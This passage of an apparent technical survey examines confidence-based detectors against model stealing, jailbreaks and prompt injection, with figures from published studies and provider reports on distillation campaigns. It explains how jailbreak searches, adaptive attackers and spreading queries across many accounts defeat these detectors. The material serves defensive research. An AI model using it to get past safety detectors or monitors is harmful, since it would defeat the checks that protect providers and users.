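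D-ADD's shorter window makes it harder to evade by switching accounts. D-ADD fills a new account's window with training images, so the first few queries are likely to pass. A thief who abandoned each account after 16 queries would need 3,125 accounts to send 50,000 queries, while a window of 64 would reduce this to about 780. Mei and colleagues also mention thousands of accounts, but they assume an attack with 6 million queries, and KnockoffNets never used more than 60,000 in their own experiments.

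Providers can make it harder to use many accounts by verifying identities, limiting the rate of queries or charging in advance. Atli and colleagues considered requiring customers to pay for more than 100,000 queries at once, which would make thousands of accounts unaffordable but would also exclude small customers. The researchers think that rate limits and authentication only slow a theft.

For these reasons some researchers prefer to judge queries without using identity. *FlowGuard* (2026) argues that PRADA and FDINet can't detect anything until each identity has sent enough queries, and proposes a detector that doesn't depend on identity. Yang and colleagues also classify single queries, by looking for the traces that image generators leave behind. Their detector correctly flagged about 95% of queries from data-free attacks, with 4% false alarms. So one query can be enough when the attack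 leaves a mark on every image. But this detector has no basis for flagging the natural photographs that KnockoffNets uses, and it would presumably flag an honest customer who wanted to classify computer-generated pictures.

### What a flag is worth

The earlier base-rate example showed that most flags are false when the target is rare, and we can do the same calculation for model stealing from published results. Mei and colleagues report an FPR at 95% TPR of 34.46% for the MSP on CIFAR-10. They count honest queries as the positives, so the detector accepts 95% of honest queries and misses 34.46% of malicious ones. If a service receives 100,000 queries and 1% are malicious, the detector catches about 655 of the 1,000 malicious queries and also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only about 12% of the flags are correct.

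The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of malicious queries and for two less favourable results. In the second column, honest customers send STL-10 pictures and the detector catches 42% of malicious queries. The third uses the 33% that Atli and colleagues measured for ImageNet queries. All three assume that 5% of honest queries are flagged.

| Malicious share of queries | Correct flags, test images | Correct flags, STL-10 customers | Correct flags, Atli and colleagues |
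|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| 10% | 59% | 48% | 42% |
| 1% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The figures from Mei and colleagues may be even worse than they appear. When the honest USPS customers send three kinds of digit instead of ten, and so fewer queries, the AUPR for the MSP rises from 96.6% to 98.9%, while the AUROC barely changes. If honest queries were the positives, making them rarer should lower the AUPR, so the positives seem to be the malicious queries, contrary to the stated convention. If the same is true for the FPR, catching 95% of malicious queries means flagging 34.46% of honest ones. The service would then get 950 correct flags and about 34,100 false ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

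Precision also falls for better detectors when malicious queries are rare. Xie and colleagues, who count malicious queries as positive, varied the malicious share in their CIFAR-10 test. SAME's AUPR fell from 94% when half of the queries were malicious to 51% when 1% were, while its AUROC fell only from 89% to 87%. AUPR rises with the share of positives even when a detector separates the two groups no better, so the higher AUPR is not by itself evidence of the improved ability to identify malicious queries that they describe.

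Counting flags by account, as AMAO does, makes a thief easier to identify. Suppose one account sends all 1,000 malicious queries, and 99 honest customers send 1,000 queries each. The thief would have about 655 flags. Each honest customer would have about 50, with a standard deviation of 7 if false alarms are independent. These counts are easy to tell apart, even though 88% of the individual flags are false.

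Splitting the theft over 100 accounts, with ten queries each, would not hide it either. A rule that flagged any account with at least five low scores in its first ten queries would catch 91% of these accounts and only about one honest account in 16,000. The weak point, as with AMAO's ratings, is the assumption that an account's scores are independent of one another. An honest customer with consistently unusual pictures would accumulate flags as a thief does.

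### Choosing a response

Whether a flag justifies action depends on what the action does to honest customers. If the owner acts on all 4,950 false flags and 655 correct ones, the action affects 7.6 honest queries for each malicious one. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of spoiling one malicious query is more than 7.6 times the harm of affecting one honest query. A single answer contributes very little to a clone that needs tens of thousands, so the harm to each honest customer has to be small.

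False answers are hard to justify on this basis. Atli and colleagues note that they may be unacceptable in a service such as malware detection, where one could lead a customer to run a dangerous file. Xie and colleagues tried refusing to answer, and also tried a milder response that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving the prediction, with harder puzzles for more suspicious scores. An honest customer who triggers a puzzle loses some time but still gets the right answer, while a thief loses time on thousands of queries.

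Yang and colleagues add the same constant to every class probability, then rescale them to sum to one. With ten classes and a constant of 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.23, but the order of the classes doesn't change. Honest customers who need only the top class are therefore unaffected, but so is a thief who trains on hard labels. Even with soft labels, the method only reduced the accuracy of the clone from one data-free attack from 88% to 54%.

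Their complete system reduced that clone to 12%, mainly by cutting off the attacker's account, which it does once an account has sent 50,000 queries and more than half look malicious. Waiting for that much evidence makes it unlikely that the system will cut off an honest customer. A data-free attack that needs 20 million queries has barely started by then, but a KnockoffNets attacker with a budget of 50,000 queries would already have finished.

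## Confidence as a warning sign in language models

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A reply therefore has one MSP per token, which is the probability the model assigned to the most likely token at that step.

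Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model computes these invented probabilities for the first token of its reply.

| First token | Probability | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | "Canberra." |
| The | 0.40 | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| It | 0.10 | "It is Canberra." |
| All others | 0.05 | |

The MSP is only 0.45, although nearly all of the probability leads to the right answer. The photograph of the dog that could be any of three breeds had a low MSP for a similar reason, but the model could have chosen the wrong breed, whereas here it is only choosing its wording. The MSP can just as easily be misleadingly high. If the model has already written "Syd", the next token, "ney", may have a probability of 0.99 whether or not Sydney is the right answer, because little else fits the spelling.

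Combining the token probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.12, so long replies score low whether or not they are right. Averaging the log probabilities, as Williams and Renals did for the frames of a phone, corrects for length but still mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing.

It is also hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web. Almost every long prompt is a new sequence of words, but few have a subject or style that the web lacks. Developers also train the model in stages, first on a vast range of text and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can resemble text from the first stage but be unlike any example from the second.

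### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties, because one answer is right and a single letter identifies it. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, 2024) tested 14 chat models on 21,407 such questions, phrasing each question two ways. They told the models to reply with a letter and no explanation, and recorded the MSP of the token that gave the letter. The table shows eight of the models, with all figures averaged over five sets of questions. The AUROCs measure how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

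| Model | Answers correct | AUROC of the MSP | AUROC of the maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

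The MSP predicted errors better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. It beat the maximum logit on 10 of the 12 models for which Plaut and colleagues had both, which agrees with the results for error detection in images. Most of the models were overconfident, and calibration did not clearly improve with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. Kadavath and others had earlier found good calibration in models that had only been pretrained. Plaut and colleagues conclude that training for chat distorts the information in the probabilities without erasing it.

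Lucky guesses probably explain part of the link between accuracy and AUROC, because no confidence score can predict which guesses will be right. The average AUROC was only 57.9% on WinoGrande, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, compared with 67.8% on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues. Plaut and colleagues find this puzzling, since the models' accuracy was similar on both, at 59.3% and 58.3%. But WinoGrande offers two options and HellaSwag four, so random guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and only 25% on HellaSwag, and more of the correct answers on WinoGrande were probably lucky.

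Suppose that a model either has the answer or guesses evenly among the options. An accuracy of 59.3% with two options then means that it has the answer to about 19% of the questions, and that more than two thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly separated answers from guesses would have an AUROC of only 66%, compared with 88% for HellaSwag. Real models don't divide questions so neatly, but allowing for chance makes the weak result on WinoGrande much less surprising. The same applies to Falcon 7B, whose accuracy was close to chance.

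A model's accuracy doesn't fully explain its AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 16 points, so a developer would have to measure the AUROC for each model.

Plaut and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost c points and declining scored 0. With calibrated probabilities, answering is worthwhile when

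MSP > c / (1 + c),

which is Chow's rule with different costs. The threshold would be 1/2 for c = 1 and 2/3 for c = 2. Because the probabilities were not calibrated, Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold from 20 questions with known answers. With c = 2, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. With c = 1, the two strongest models gained almost nothing. Some of the larger gains among weak models mean little, because a model with a negative score can reach zero by declining every question.

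The newest models in this study date from 2024, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. Many current models reason at length before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning, so it may be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. The trend across these 14 models is therefore weak evidence about how well the same score works on such models.

### The first token and jailbreaks

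A jailbreak is a prompt meant to defeat a model's refusals. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, proposed detecting jailbreaks from the MSP of the first token in the reply. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), has four steps:

1. Add a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
2. Compute the logits for the first token of the reply.
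3. Divide them by a temperature, apply the softmax and take the largest probability.
4. Flag the prompt if this probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the model continue its reply.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a jailbreak might lower the first token's probability. One is that safety training leaves some probability on a refusal even when the attack succeeds, so the probability is split between complying and refusing. If so, the score detects this split rather than harmful intent. A plainly harmful request that the model firmly refuses would presumably get a high score and go unflagged, but this does little damage because the model has refused it anyway.

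The added instruction is meant to widen the gap. In an analysis of how much each part of the input influenced the first token, the instruction had more influence with ordinary prompts than with jailbreaks. The temperature helps because it can change which of two inputs scores higher, as it can with images.

Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of three open models: Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The next table shows the effect of each component on the smaller versions. AutoDAN is an automated search that produces readable jailbreaks, and Cipher disguises a request by encoding it.

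| AUROC | First token alone | With temperature | With instruction | With both (FJD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 | 87% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 16% | 17% | 79% | 80% |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco | 66% | 71% | 84% | 89% |
| Cipher, Llama 2 | 92% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Cipher, Vicuna | 64% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Cipher, Guanaco | 48% | 49% | 82% | 83% |

The plain MSP worked well on Llama 2, but on Vicuna it ranked AutoDAN prompts backwards, usually giving jailbreaks higher scores than ordinary prompts. The way such attacks work may explain this. An automated search looks for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful reply, including its first token, as probable as possible. A successful search can therefore raise the first-token probability, which has to be low for the detector to flag the prompt, much as Hein and colleagues' search raised the MSP of noise images. The outcome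 depends heavily on the model. Against GCG, another automated search, the MSP with temperature but no instruction had an AUROC of 99% on Llama 2 7B and 3% on Vicuna 7B.

A reversed detector would catch the attack with an AUROC of 16% but miss Cipher, whose prompts scored lower than ordinary ones on the same Vicuna model. With the instruction, both attacks' scores differ from those of ordinary prompts in the same direction. But against a third automated attack, AdvPrompter, the instruction lowered the AUROC on Vicuna 13B from 90% to 72%.

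Across all six models and the main attacks, including 28 handwritten ones, the complete method had AUROCs between 75% and 99%. It usually beat the three detectors it was compared with. Chen and colleagues also tested it on prompts that had been developed on other models and still worked on Llama 3 8B or ChatGPT 3.5. Its AUROC was 88% to 94% on Llama 3 8B and 94% to 96% on ChatGPT 3.5.

### False alarms and informed attackers

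The AUROCs do not show the substantial number of false alarms. The next table gives the results for AutoDAN at the thresholds Chen and colleagues used, with jailbreaks as the positive class.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68% | 23% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 12% |
| Guanaco 7B | 82% | 19% |
| Guanaco 13B | 87% | 44% |

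The test used equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks, even on Llama 2 13B, so the score alone could not justify refusing a customer. It could still be used to select prompts for a check that takes more compute.

FJD adds little computing time. On one set of prompts, Llama 2 took 394 seconds without a detector and 396 seconds with FJD, compared with 1,568 seconds for SmoothLLM, a rival method that runs altered copies of each prompt. But FJD's added instruction also affects replies to legitimate users. On one of Chen and colleagues' two tests of reply quality, the model's win rate rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, an improvement larger than the small effect they describe. The model's owner also needs example jailbreaks to set up FJD, because Chen and colleagues chose the temperature that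 gave the best detection on training data.

A learned version replaces the instruction with a string of numbers and adjusts them until ordinary prompts give a first-token probability near 1 and jailbreaks give nearly uniform probabilities. This resembles outlier exposure, except that the model stays fixed. Training on GCG and AutoDAN prompts raised the AUROC against AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B from 80% to 99.7%. The AUROC against Cipher, which was absent from training, rose from 86% to 93%.

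An attacker who knows both the model and the detector can evade detection. When Chen and colleagues included the detector in the attacker's search, the AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Prompts prepared in this way on other models were still easy to detect, with AUROCs of about 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, but this would help only until an attacker discovered it.

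### Are jailbreaks out-of-distribution?

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for the low scores, which is that jailbreaks are out-of-distribution for the model. They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their own comparisons counts against a simple version of it. They tested a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

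perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ)),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A text made of improbable tokens has a high perplexity, so the detector flags high values.

Perplexity detected GCG prompts, which contain unreadable strings, with AUROCs of 96% to 99%. Its AUROCs for Cipher were 1% to 3%, because Cipher prompts had lower perplexity than nearly all the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to Cipher's fixed format. The first-token score still detected Cipher prompts on most models when the instruction was present.

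Low perplexity doesn't prove that a prompt is typical, since highly repetitive text is also easy to predict. But the result makes it hard to attribute all jailbreaks to improbable text. An encoded request may be unfamiliar only relative to safety training, which covers far less than the web, and the prompt's perplexity cannot reveal that gap.

### Confident misses by separate classifiers

Many systems screen prompts with a separate classifier. It typically has two classes, "attack" and "benign", so its MSP is a classifier's confidence in the ordinary sense. The system's owner might accept confident decisions and send uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model.

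*From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested this idea on detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. One detector, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 0.0107, so its average confidence in the wrong answer was 98.9%. Sending every prompt with an MSP of 90% or less for review would recover at most about 11% of the missed attacks, because with an average that low, no larger share can have had an attack probability of 0.1 or higher.

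Raising the temperature made these mistakes less extreme but corrected none of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. It also left the order of the scores unchanged, as it must with two classes, so the owner would have to review just as many prompts to catch the same attacks. Jev, another detector in the study, had less extreme scores on the attacks it missed, with an average attack probability of 0.163, but its probabilities were not consistently better calibrated than those of Prompt Guard 2 after temperature scaling.

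### What providers disclose about copying

For language models, companies usually call model stealing "distillation", the general name for training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is over copying without permission. A provider already computes the next-token probabilities for every reply, so it could monitor them with little extra computation. The companies' public statements describe other signals or don't identify the signal.

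Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. It describes classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" that look for distillation patterns in API traffic, including prompts that try to extract the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic also has tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. It used IP addresses, request metadata and other evidence about infrastructure to attribute campaigns to particular companies. The statement doesn't mention Claude's confidence.

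Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt suggests why confidence would be of little use. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported conclusions, which any business customer might do. Anthropic considers it suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each query can look ordinary, whereas Adaptive Misinformation assumes that an attacker's queries look unusual.

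Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the attack "in real time", but the report doesn't specify whether they relied on the prompts, the accounts or the model's probabilities. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using new methods to evade OpenAI's detection systems and using third-party services to hide where accounts came from. This implies that an account's origin matters to OpenAI's detection, but doesn't show how much.

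*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, advises the industry to detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Its summary highlights heavy use for the subscription type, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. CyberInsider adds round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several IP addresses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* calls the recommendations fairly conventional extensions of existing anomaly detection. None of these named indicators uses the model's confidence.

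China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

### Ordinary queries from many accounts

The campaigns Anthropic describes are far larger than the attacks in research on image classifiers. In February it reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account.

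Such volumes are conspicuous, but another case in the same report would be much harder to recognise from a single account. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the replies for training. It used 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. If these genuine requests resemble those from Claude's own customers, a detector that examines one query at a time has little basis for telling them apart, whatever score it uses. Links between the accounts may still reveal the operation.

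Several responses resemble the defences for image classifiers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, as Adaptive Misinformation does, and Google reports defences that can degrade a copy's performance. The agencies also warn that the companies they accuse run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic returns a reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which is similar to replacing soft labels with hard ones, but reports that some companies found ways round this.

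Neither Anthropic's February statement nor Google's account of its case gives a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers these systems affect. A detector of malicious queries also can't prevent every way of copying a model. According to Anthropic, some companies buy transcripts of other people's conversations with its models from resellers, who often saved them without the users' knowledge. The queries in those transcripts came from honest users, and the company training the copy didn't have to send any itself.
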